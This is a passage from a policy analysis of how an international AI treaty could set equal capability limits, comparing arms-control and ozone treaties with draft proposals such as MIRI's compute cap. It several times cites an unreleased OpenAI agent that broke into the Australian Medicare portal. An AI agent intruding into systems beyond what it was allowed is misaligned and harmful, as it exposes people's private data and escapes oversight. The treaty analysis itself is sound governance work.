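The number of parties should guide the choice of model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how American and Russian officials ran the START nuclear arms treaties through a joint commission that decided by consensus. When Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023, such a commission could do nothing without Russia's agreement. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention elect a 41-member executive council instead, so no single government controls the response to its own breach. A treaty between only the United States and China would look more like START and give Australia and Japan no say over AI systems that affect them.

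Each option also determines who takes part. A protocol usually inherits its parent's membership and decision rules. A new treaty can invite the states that matter most for AI, namely the United States, China and the countries that make chips. A framework convention tends to attract the most members because its obligations are the least demanding, but joining it does not bind a state to its protocols. The United States, a long-standing party to the climate convention, signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Similarly, an AI framework could have 190 parties while the leading developers remain outside the protocol that contains the limits.

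Drafters can narrow that gap by setting conditions for joining. Under the 1976 Barcelona Convention on pollution in the Mediterranean, a state must join at least one protocol to join the convention. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires at least two. An AI treaty could go further and name the protocol that every party must accept. Some states would then stay out, but a treaty with many parties would do little to restrain anyone if those parties had no duties on training.

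AI also changes so quickly that parties need a way to revise technical rules without ratifying them again. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on substances it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months after formal notice. Adding a new substance requires an amendment that each state must ratify. If an AI treaty copied this approach, its parties could lower an existing compute threshold by vote but would need ratification to start regulating something else, such as the number of copies of a model that run at once.

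The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for technical changes to its annexes. A change passes unless a party objects within 90 days, in which case the full conference decides. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the parties added that family of chemicals to the control lists in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. That is quick for a treaty, but several generations of AI models can appear in 27 months.

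Aviation's procedure for setting standards would suit equal obligations less well. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and a state that cannot comply may notify ICAO of the difference. This flexibility has helped keep nearly every country inside one aviation system. In an AI treaty, it would let a party exempt its own developers from a training limit while keeping the benefits of membership.

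### The Council of Europe convention as a base

The obvious candidate framework for an AI protocol is the only existing AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention aims to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

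Parties must adopt laws or other measures that protect human dignity, equality, privacy and transparency. They must give people who suffer serious harm to their rights a way to complain, and they must have a procedure to identify, assess and reduce risks. Each party must also consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI, but it decides for itself whether to impose one.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" that address the same risks. It declares its choice to the Council of Europe and may change it at any time. One party might therefore license its developers while another relied on guidance and voluntary pledges, and both could claim to comply. Because the duties of private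 developers can vary so much between parties, it would be hard to use the convention as the basis for equal obligations.

The exclusions create further problems. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion would usually cover a training run inside a company's data centre, but most proposals for frontier limits try to control training.

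The exception for testing could cover the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI had not released the agent, but it was operating on the open internet, so a party could reasonably treat this as testing with the potential to interfere with people's privacy. The convention would then require some measure to address the risk, though it sets no deadline for telling a foreign government about an intrusion.

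Membership is a more serious obstacle. The convention is open to the Council's members, the EU and the eleven non-member states that helped to negotiate it, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China did not take part in the negotiations. Once the convention is in force, the Council's Committee of Ministers may invite other states to join, but only with the unanimous consent of the parties, so any one party could keep China out. To join, China would also have to accept a text that others had written.

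Villalobos and Maas treat the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime as a warning. Brazil did not join until 2022 and India still has not, in part because neither helped negotiate it. Many other countries outside Europe have joined, so a regional origin does not prevent a treaty from spreading. But Russia and China backed a separate UN cybercrime treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, and an AI protocol from the Council of Europe could provoke the same response.

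The convention had not yet entered into force in September 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect three to four months after that condition is met. Sixteen countries and the EU signed in the first year, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists later signatures, including those of Bosnia and Herzegovina in December 2025 and Armenia in January 2026. But the only ratification by September 2026 was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May.

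Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means "easy to sign, harder to keep", reports an explanation from the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. He calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Signing gives a government a reputation for supporting human rights without requiring detailed changes to its laws. Governments may hesitate to ratify because entry into force would activate the conference of the parties, which could gradually develop shared expectations of how they should apply the convention.

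If this diagnosis is right, a protocol with strict limits would make ratification even harder. Amending the convention would also be slow, because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. The convention could still be useful for duties that fit its subject, such as remedies for people harmed by AI systems, but it is a poor base for limits on frontier training.

### The case for a hybrid framework convention

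Villalobos and Maas propose a separate, worldwide framework convention. They start from the usual two-step method, in which states first accept broad duties and then specify them in protocols. These duties are binding from the start, even when they require only "measures" or "steps" towards an objective. Because they are vague, more governments are willing to accept them. Most protocols are open only to parties to the parent convention, so a state that wants a say in the detailed rules has a reason to join early.

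The paper concedes that many framework conventions have been ineffective. States can join and attend the meetings without ever agreeing on a substantive protocol. The paper proposes a hybrid convention with a wide scope that also includes specific obligations, and the means to implement them, on issues where states already agree. Other issues would be left to later protocols. It describes this approach as imperfect but perhaps the most tractable option.

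Whether the hybrid would restrain frontier developers depends on what states can agree on. They could plausibly agree on incident reporting, given the German and Singaporean proposals and the new channel between Washington and Beijing. A general statement that people must keep control of AI would also attract wide support, but a cap on training would not, at least while the United States rejects international AI rules. The first version of a hybrid convention might therefore require states to report accidents without restricting development of the systems that cause them.

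That could still be a worthwhile start. Reporting duties would give governments shared evidence and bring their technical staff into regular contact, and both would help if a serious accident later changed the politics. But governments might present the convention as proof that they had dealt with the problem. The convention could reduce that risk by setting a deadline for the parties to vote on a protocol with limits, although it couldn't force them to vote yes.

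Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a similar instrument in 2024 for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. As Villalobos and Maas describe it, their Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges would share AI's benefits worldwide, reduce its severe global risks, and ensure legitimate and effective decisions about its future. The promise of benefits gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join. But it also widens the negotiation, and governments that disagree about access to technology could hold up safety rules until they get what they want.

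Another difficulty arises when one party breaks the rules. Villalobos and Maas classify framework conventions as law-making treaties, in which each state must perform its duties whatever the others do. This arrangement suits a duty to report accidents, because one state's reports are useful even if another sends none. It suits a ban on advanced training much less well, because no government is likely to hold back its own companies while a rival party openly ignores the ban.

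Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets each party suspend a treaty for itself if another party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others. Lawyers often give disarmament treaties as the example. An AI convention could keep its reporting and safety duties unconditional and place the training limits in a protocol with its own suspension clause. The clause should require a finding by the treaty's governing body first, so that a government can't use an unproved accusation as an excuse to resume training.

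How often parties would need such a clause depends partly on their incentives. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their argument leaves open what each should do if it doubts that the other will hold back. If each government prefers restraint when its rival also holds back, reliable evidence of the other's conduct may be enough to keep both within the limits. If a government would rather race even against a restrained rival, evidence alone won't stop it, and the treaty must also make racing worse for it than restraint.

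### How treaties word a general obligation

A treaty's opening articles usually contain its general obligations, the core duties that apply equally to every party. The two best-known weapons treaties handle them very differently.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its parties into two classes. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states make them. Under Article II, every other party promises not to make or acquire them. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. India, which tested its first device in 1974, has always refused to join and calls the treaty discriminatory.

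The Chemical Weapons Convention has a single class of party. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help "anyone" do so. The United States and Russia, which held the largest stockpiles when the convention entered into force, had to destroy them under the same article that bound countries with none. The convention now has 193 parties.

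Drafters of an AI treaty will face pressure to copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between states that have nuclear weapons and states that agree not to acquire them. Today's leading companies would like to keep their existing models while the treaty stops others from building equivalents, and their governments may make that a condition of joining. Such a bargain might be the only one available, since almost every state accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its unequal terms. But a coalition could not claim to apply equal obligations if it told an outside developer to stop below a level its own companies had already passed. If existing models stay in use, drafters could require them to meet the same safety standard as new ones by a fixed date.

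The chemical model also needs adapting. The convention defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose, because many poisonous substances have peaceful uses in industry. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but not for filling a shell. Purpose is a poor guide to dangerous AI, because a company with entirely commercial aims could build a system it cannot control. The prohibition therefore has to depend on what a system can do, how developers make it, or both.

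Published drafts of AI treaties use different triggers for their obligations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil whose main provision bans developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. A company can tell in advance whether a planned training run would break that rule, and a court can apply it without deciding what counts as dangerous. However, the rule may forbid a harmless large model and permit a harmful small one. The draft also provides for emergency plans, whistleblower protection and a commitment to avoid an arms race. It leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations, which would make the treaty quicker to conclude but weaker in its first years.

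The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would restrict training only once there is evidence of danger, whereas a compute cap takes effect as soon as its treaty does. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for parties, including at least the United States and China, to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI comes too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when AI had reached that point. The longer version, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), also covers malicious use and malfunction.

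Governments that doubt the danger can accept a conditional duty more easily, because it requires little of them until the institutes find a serious risk. That finding is the weak point, because a government that wanted its companies to continue could press its own institute to disagree. The treaty would need a rule for split opinions, such as an automatic halt when a fixed number of institutes report danger. The words "within their borders" leave another gap, because a company could continue its training on rented machines in a country that has not joined the treaty.

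MIRI's draft treaty contains the broadest duty. In Article I, parties commit not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from building it. The ban also covers work that would bring superintelligence materially closer, since nobody knows exactly which step would produce it. Later articles set specific rules on training, chips, research, verification and responses to violations. The duty applies equally to leading and lagging states, which is one way it goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

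In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the drafters describe the text as illustrative, say they are not experts in international law, and expect its contents to be divided among several treaties eventually. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds a plan for reaching the full agreement in stages, which would fit a framework convention with successive protocols. The opening article could not work as a criminal law by itself, so the text has to rely mostly on its specific rules. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a particular experiment brought superintelligence closer, and a researcher could not know beforehand whether it would.

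### From the state to the developer

The Chemical Weapons Convention carries its opening duties down to companies through Article VII, which tells each party what its national law must contain.

A party must prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the convention forbids a state to do, and must back the prohibition with criminal penalties. It must not permit the forbidden activity in any place under its control, which can include territory it occupies abroad. It must also extend its criminal law to its own citizens wherever they are. A chemist from a party state who makes nerve gas in a non-party state commits a crime under their own country's law, even if the host country has no objection.

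The same structure would cover most of the important cases in AI. A party would have to bind its private laboratories, its foreign-owned data centres and its researchers who move abroad. But the last of these duties applies only to natural persons (human beings). A company incorporated in a party state can set up a laboratory in a non-party, staff it with foreigners and stay outside the criminal law that the treaty requires, as long as no one in the party state helps. Frontier AI depends on multinational companies, which chemical weapons programmes have seldom done, so an AI treaty should extend the duty to companies as well.

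Article VII also requires each party to name a national authority as its contact point, report the laws it has passed and give other parties legal assistance. These duties make inaction visible, but a sizeable minority of parties still lack complete legislation, although the convention has been in force since 1997. Many of them have little or no chemical industry, which limits the harm. Under an AI treaty, a party without a law could become a convenient place to train AI models, and the coalition might reasonably withhold benefits until that party passed one.

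Broad wording can cause problems in national courts too. The United States passed a law that copied the convention's broad definitions, and federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on a door knob, car door and mailbox to hurt her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. An AI law criminalizing conduct that would "advance dangerous AI" would risk similar problems. The treaty should define the forbidden conduct precisely enough for a legislature to copy the definition into a criminal statute.

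### A model clause

A clause that draws on these precedents and repairs their main gaps could read:

> 1. No Party shall develop, acquire or deploy a prohibited AI system, or assist anyone to do so.
> 2. Each Party shall prohibit by law, and shall prevent, the same conduct by any person or public body in any place under its jurisdiction or control, and by its nationals and companies incorporated under its law, wherever they act.
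> 3. Before a Party allows a developer from a non-party to sell AI systems in its territory, or to obtain chips or computing services from it, the Party shall require that developer to show, with the same evidence, that it meets the standards the Party applies to its own developers.
> 4. The Conference of the Parties shall define prohibited AI systems in Annex I and may revise the definition by a two-thirds vote. Each revision shall bind every Party.

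The words "No Party" put all states in one class, whatever their companies have already built. The paragraph makes no exception for armed forces or intelligence agencies, so a military laboratory has the same duty as a commercial one. Some governments would refuse to join on those terms. If the others agreed to an exception, they should write it into the treaty and limit it, because a general reference to national security would let each government decide for itself whether it was exempt.

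The phrase "assist anyone" follows the Chemical Weapons Convention. The equivalent clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty only forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping non-nuclear-weapon states, so they can still help one another. In an AI treaty, "assist anyone" prohibits a party from moving forbidden research to a friendly non-party and paying for it there.

The phrase "prohibit by law, and shall prevent" contains two duties. A government meets the duty to prohibit by passing a statute. To meet the duty to prevent, it must also enforce the statute, with enough staff and money to find violations. The treaty should state whether the duty to prevent requires reasonable effort or a guaranteed result. Reasonable effort is more realistic, since no government can promise that nobody will break its law.

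"Any person or public body" avoids the exemption for licensed and state laboratories that Security Council Resolution 1540 would allow. "Jurisdiction or control" covers a data centre on the party's territory, even when a foreign developer uses it from abroad, and facilities at an overseas base that the party runs. The reference to companies fills the gap in Article VII. A separately incorporated foreign subsidiary would still not be covered, but the parent would break the law at home if it supplied the subsidiary with money, staff or model parameters for the forbidden work.

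Paragraph 3 is the part that applies to outside developers, and it respects the third-state rule because it places the duty on the party. The words "on the same evidence" matter as much as the standards, because without them a party could admit a foreign model based on a signed assurance while its own companies had to open their records to inspectors.

Paragraph 4 borrows its voting rule from the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. It is likely to meet the most resistance from legislatures because it lets other countries change a rule that binds their citizens. In 2006 a US federal appeals court refused to treat a later decision by the Protocol's parties as enforceable domestic law, partly because of doubts about handing lawmaking power to an international body. The United States, and any country with a similar constitution, would need a domestic regulator to adopt each revision under powers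 the legislature had already granted. The annex should therefore set a deadline for adopting revisions, or developers in different party states could work under different definitions for years.

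## Setting capability limits that apply equally

A treaty that bans "prohibited AI systems", as the model clause does, needs a definition that engineers and courts can apply. Drafters can limit training computation, concentrations of chips, research, deployment, or what a finished system can do in tests. Each limit fails to cover some dangerous work, so a treaty would probably combine several. The limits also differ in how easily a coalition can apply them to an outside developer.

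### What a treaty can limit

Most proposals start with a cap on training computation, because more computation generally makes a model more capable. The coalition can write the same cap into its own statutes and into the conditions it sets for outside developers. Compliance is harder to prove, because a finished model doesn't show how much computation went into training it. Calculating that requires the number of parameters, which anyone can count in a published model, and the amount of training data, which is in the developer's records.

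The compute limit also needs a rule for counting operations, because otherwise two developers could do the same training and report different amounts. Miotti and MIRI both propose a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which are faster and less precise. Under MIRI's rule, a developer counts the 16-bit equivalent or every operation in the format it used, whichever is higher.

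A limit on concentrations of chips restricts the means of training AI models. A party to the treaty can apply it to every data centre on its territory, whoever rents the machines, but has no authority over data centres in non-party states. Owners there would have to accept the limit in return for something they need, such as more chips. Exactly the same rule could then apply to them.

Ideally, a treaty would limit what AI systems can do, as MIRI would also prefer. But nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it, so a capability limit often takes effect after the dangerous system exists. Tests are also unreliable. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, changing a test's prompts can change a model's score significantly, and the British government's AI institute has said that tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Righetti says that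 a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still not help an amateur make a weapon.

Tests have the advantage that the coalition can apply them to some outside developers' models. It can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters the developer has published, and test it without the developer's permission. It can also require a test before a closed model goes on sale in a party state. Neither method works on a model that a laboratory in a non-party state does not release.

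Research is the hardest activity to limit abroad, because a party can forbid only its own researchers to work on a method. Under MIRI's draft, developers may use only techniques on an approved list for runs above 10²² FLOP. A coalition could ask an outside developer to show from its training code that it had kept to the same list. This check would cover products the developer wanted to sell, but not its unpublished experiments.

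Limits on deployment are the easiest to apply equally, because selling a system in a party state happens on that state's territory. However, they do little about the internal use of unreleased systems, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Deployment limits are also weak against open-weight models, because users keep their copies even if the developer withdraws the original.

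### The arithmetic behind MIRI's limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ must report it first, open its code and data to review, and wait for written approval. Smaller runs need no permission. Models from before the agreement may stay in use, but developers may use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

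The chip limit supports the training limits by making a large secret run very slow. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second (990 TFLOP/s). Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 50 percent of that, or 4.95 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each.

- Sixteen chips perform 16 × 4.95 × 10¹⁴ = 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.
- They reach 10²² FLOP in about 1.26 million seconds, or 15 days.
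- They reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 126 million seconds, or four years.
- A thousand chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2 million seconds, or 23 days.

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could break the reporting rule in about two weeks but would need about four years to break the ban. MIRI's estimates are half as long, at 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes 8-bit training, which runs about twice as fast on an H100.

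Combining many small clusters would remove the delay. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips contain 1,008 chips, worth about $31 million in total at 2025 prices. If they could work together efficiently, they could complete a 10²⁴ run in just over three weeks. The draft therefore treats chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by fast connections, or share a task.

The cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ in mid-2025. The largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). MIRI starts this low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because a low cap leaves a margin in case training methods improve. But the cap would also forbid many new models that are no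 more dangerous than ones already in public use.

Other drafters have set different compute thresholds for different purposes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a draft by Tolga Bilge that would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10²⁵ FLOP but does not ban them. A coalition that adopted one of these thresholds would also have to decide whether crossing it should trigger a report, a safety review or a ban.

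### How a fixed cap loses force

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, then t years after the parties set the cap, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does as much as a run of

10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP

would have done at the start. If g is 3, the figure after three years is 2.7 × 10²⁵. For comparison, MIRI's summary identifies GPT-4 as the first model above 10²⁵. If g is 6, the figure is about 2.2 × 10²⁶, which is close to the scale of the largest runs in early 2026. A developer could then obey the cap completely and still build something comparable to a recent frontier model.

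Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts it between 2 and 6, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 6. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, gives a range of 3 to 60. At 60, a 10²⁴ run would equal a 6 × 10²⁵ run after one year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into a g of about 2.5, where g is the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year. Half the weight goes to the cost of running models, so the figure only partly reflects training. Another of the four estimates is that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Its confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a g between 1.8 and 6.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*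 (2025) compared models with similar training budgets and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its capability scale.

| Assumed g | Source of the assumption | What a 10²⁴ run equals after three years | Time 16 H100s would then need to match a 10²⁴ run of today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Tadepalli, counting only gains that work at every scale | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | About 3 years |
| 2.5 | Tadepalli, combined estimate | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | About 3 months |
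| 3 | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 54 days |
| 6 | *From AGI to ASI* | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 7 days |

The lowest figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which finds that many efficiency improvements help large runs much more than small ones. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but at only 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain could be as little as 20-fold. Some of the progress therefore happened because developers kept moving to larger runs, where the new methods worked better. A cap would stop that movement, so g might be lower under a treaty than it has been without one.

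Drafters shouldn't rely on progress under a compute cap being as slow as it was in experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers who could no longer use large runs would have a strong reason to improve small ones, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit on computation could have that effect. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is also 100 million times larger than those experiments, so their results may not apply.

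To hold capability steady, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap. With g at 3, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² after three years. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100s to about 0.6. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the limit would cover ordinary home computers after roughly three and a half to five years. MIRI doubts that governments could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to try. This is its main argument for restricting research as well as training.

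### Why research outside the treaty matters

Once a laboratory publishes a better training method, developers everywhere can use it. A discovery in a non-party can therefore raise the capability of a lawful 10²⁴ run in every party state, even though the laboratory that made it may never approach the cap itself. MIRI cites an estimate that one such discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress.

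The pace of efficiency gains depends on how much research people do. In Tadepalli's central estimate, efficiency improves about 2.1-fold each time cumulative research doubles. Suppose the parties do 90 percent of current research and stop all of it, while the rest continues at its present rate. On Tadepalli's figures, the yearly gain would fall from about 2.5-fold to about 1.1-fold. If the parties did only half of the world's research, the gain in the first year would still be about 1.5-fold. These are rough illustrations with invented shares, but they show how much the slowdown depends on membership.

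The calculation assumes that people do the research. Barnett points out that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the work themselves. A non-party with enough chips could then make rapid progress with very few experts. Tadepalli's model produced self-sustaining acceleration without additional chips or staff in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli stresses that this share isn't a probability. If that happened, g would rise each year, and any schedule for lowering the cap would soon be out of date.

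A coalition can respond by trying to bring the main research countries into the treaty, which would lower g, or by measuring g and adjusting its limits. It needs to measure and adjust even if those countries join, because some research will continue in secret or in states that never join.

### Three meanings of equality

A coalition that promises equal limits could mean that every developer faces the same rule, that compliance burdens them all equally, or that everyone has the same rights in making the rule. These promises can conflict. For example, a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is the same rule for a company that wants to train at 10²⁶ and a laboratory that will never pass 10²¹, but only the company has to change its plans.

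If the United States joined, the cap would cut a leading American company's largest new training runs to a hundredth of their size or less, so it would have to give up more of its plans than any other kind of developer. But under MIRI's draft it could keep selling the models it had already trained, while no newcomer could lawfully train an equivalent. That advantage would last as long as research stayed frozen. If efficiency instead kept tripling each year, a new 10²⁴ model would catch up with an old 10²⁶ model in a little over four years. The company would have no vote on changes to the cap, but its government could veto them.

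Miotti's draft is much stricter for this company. It prohibits possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them, so the company would have to withdraw its best existing models. Newcomers and established companies would then face the same limit, but the American government would be less likely to join. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

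The cap itself would disrupt a Chinese open-weight developer less. Based on the 2025 figures, DeepSeek would have to cut its training runs to about a third or a quarter of their size. A rule against releasing dangerous models would affect it more, because a company that publishes a model's parameters can't add safeguards or shut the model down later, as it could if it sold access to a closed model. Applying the same release rule to both kinds of company could therefore still prohibit the open-weight developer's whole way of doing business. A fair rule would be based on what users can do with a model after release, including after they remove its safeguards, and would apply the same test to any closed model that thieves could plausibly steal. China would have the same veto as the United States only if it joined.

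A small laboratory in a non-party state has the least influence and may face the greatest cost for its size. Suppose each approval costs a developer $100,000 in staff time and record-keeping, and an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour. At the rate used above, a 10²² run takes about 5,600 chip-hours and costs about $14,000, so the approval costs about seven times as much as the training. A 10²⁴ run costs about $1.4 million, so the same approval adds only about 7 percent.

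MIRI's draft treaty would apply different rules to a laboratory in a non-party state. It presumes that parties will refuse to sell AI chips to any non-party, however carefully the buyer behaves, while developers in party states may train up to 10²⁴ FLOP with approval. This difference gives states a reason to join, but it makes the obligations unequal. Under equal obligations, the laboratory could obtain chips if it accepted the same monitoring and produced the same evidence as a developer inside the treaty.

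Equal limits can mean the same rule, the same burden, or equal rights in making the rule. The coalition should insist on the same rule, including the same standard of proof, because a dangerous system is no safer when its developer is small or poor. It can reduce some of the difference in burden by paying for inspections or using shorter forms for small runs. Equal rights in making the rule are a separate problem for developers whose governments have not joined.

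### Two classes or two timetables

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol both treat groups of states differently, but in opposite ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty classifies states by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, so nothing a state does now can change its class. States without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of all their nuclear material, but the treaty places no such duty on the five nuclear-weapon states. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but it sets no deadline.

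The Montreal Protocol set the same final limits for developed and developing countries but gave them different deadlines. Developed countries had to end nearly all use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by 1996. Developing countries qualified for later deadlines if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person each year. They had to freeze their CFC use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. Since 2010 the same ban has applied to both groups, and a fund paid for by the richer countries helped the others meet it.

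MIRI's draft is a little like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because developers may keep large models they trained before the agreement takes effect. Unequal treaties can still achieve a lot. Many people credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear powers low, although India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and North Korea left. A fixed end date for the exemption of old models would make the draft more like the Montreal Protocol on ozone.

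An AI treaty can't simply copy the ozone timetable either. Damage to the ozone layer built up gradually, so a country that used few CFCs could safely take longer to stop. With AI, a single training run might cause the harm. A state with ten extra years to comply with the training ban would be an obvious place for the most ambitious laboratories to go. At g = 3, a fixed 10²⁴ run would become about 59,000 times more effective over those ten years.

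Delays would be much safer for administrative duties. A party with few chips could have several extra years to build a licensing office or put its register of clusters online, provided the ban on large runs applied from the start. As with the CFC rule, eligibility should depend on a numerical limit. In a country with only 100 H100-equivalents, a developer using all of them would need nearly eight months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The delay should end once the country's stock exceeds the limit. To keep obligations equal, small developers in non-parties should get the same extra time as those in party states.

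### The objection that outsiders have no vote

An outside developer may fairly complain that the coalition expects it to follow rules that neither it nor its government helped write. The usual answer, that its government can join and vote, would fail under MIRI's draft because the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China. Other parties may take part in some discussions by invitation, but they have no vote on the thresholds. Each run above 10²² FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, wherever it takes place. If Brazil joined, a Brazilian laboratory would still need permission from two foreign governments, and Brazil would have no say over their laboratories. MIRI defends the small council as quicker and closer to the real distribution of power, and its draft requires council members to pay the regular budget.

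The objection that non-signatories have no say in the thresholds has a much stronger answer if every party to the treaty can vote on them. A government that stays out then chooses to give up its vote in return for avoiding the treaty's duties. Letting it vote anyway would be unreasonable, because it could help loosen limits that its own developers were free to ignore.

People abroad who could be harmed by a developer's work also have no vote on the rules that govern it. Australians had no say in the American laws that governed OpenAI when its agent entered their Medicare portal. Leaving the rules entirely to a developer's home government therefore also imposes decisions on people who never agreed to them. This doesn't justify every rule a coalition might make, but it weakens the claim that the absence of a treaty is neutral.

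Non-signatories have the most reason to complain about a capability limit when the coalition sets it to suit its own companies. For example, the coalition could choose a cap just above what its own developers plan to train and just below what a foreign rival has announced. The best protection is to make the coalition's developers obey the same limit from the same day, because governments are less likely to adopt a needlessly harsh rule if it costs their own companies money. This protection is incomplete, since established companies may welcome a strict cap that keeps newcomers out of their market.

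Outside developers should have procedural rights even though they have no vote. The coalition could publish a proposed threshold with its evidence and invite comments from anyone affected. It could give written reasons for refusing a developer and let the developer appeal to a panel that includes experts from non-parties. Governments that cooperate without joining could attend technical meetings, as cooperating non-members do in fisheries commissions. Outsiders would not control the rule, but the coalition would find it much harder to hide favouritism towards its own companies.

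### Changing a threshold without rewriting the treaty

The numbers belong in the annex that the parties can revise by vote under the model clause. Proposals differ on how often to revise them. Under Miotti's draft, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the cap. If efficiency tripled each year (g = 3), the cap could be three times too high by the next meeting. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a recommendation by Heim and Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Efficiency would then improve by only about 20 percent between revisions, but governments would struggle to negotiate that often.

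MIRI would give most of the work to a technical body, which would test new models to see whether the thresholds were still low enough, then propose changes. The body's director could alter a threshold immediately if waiting created a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could block approval. A government whose companies were about to benefit from a loose cap could therefore keep it loose by withholding approval.

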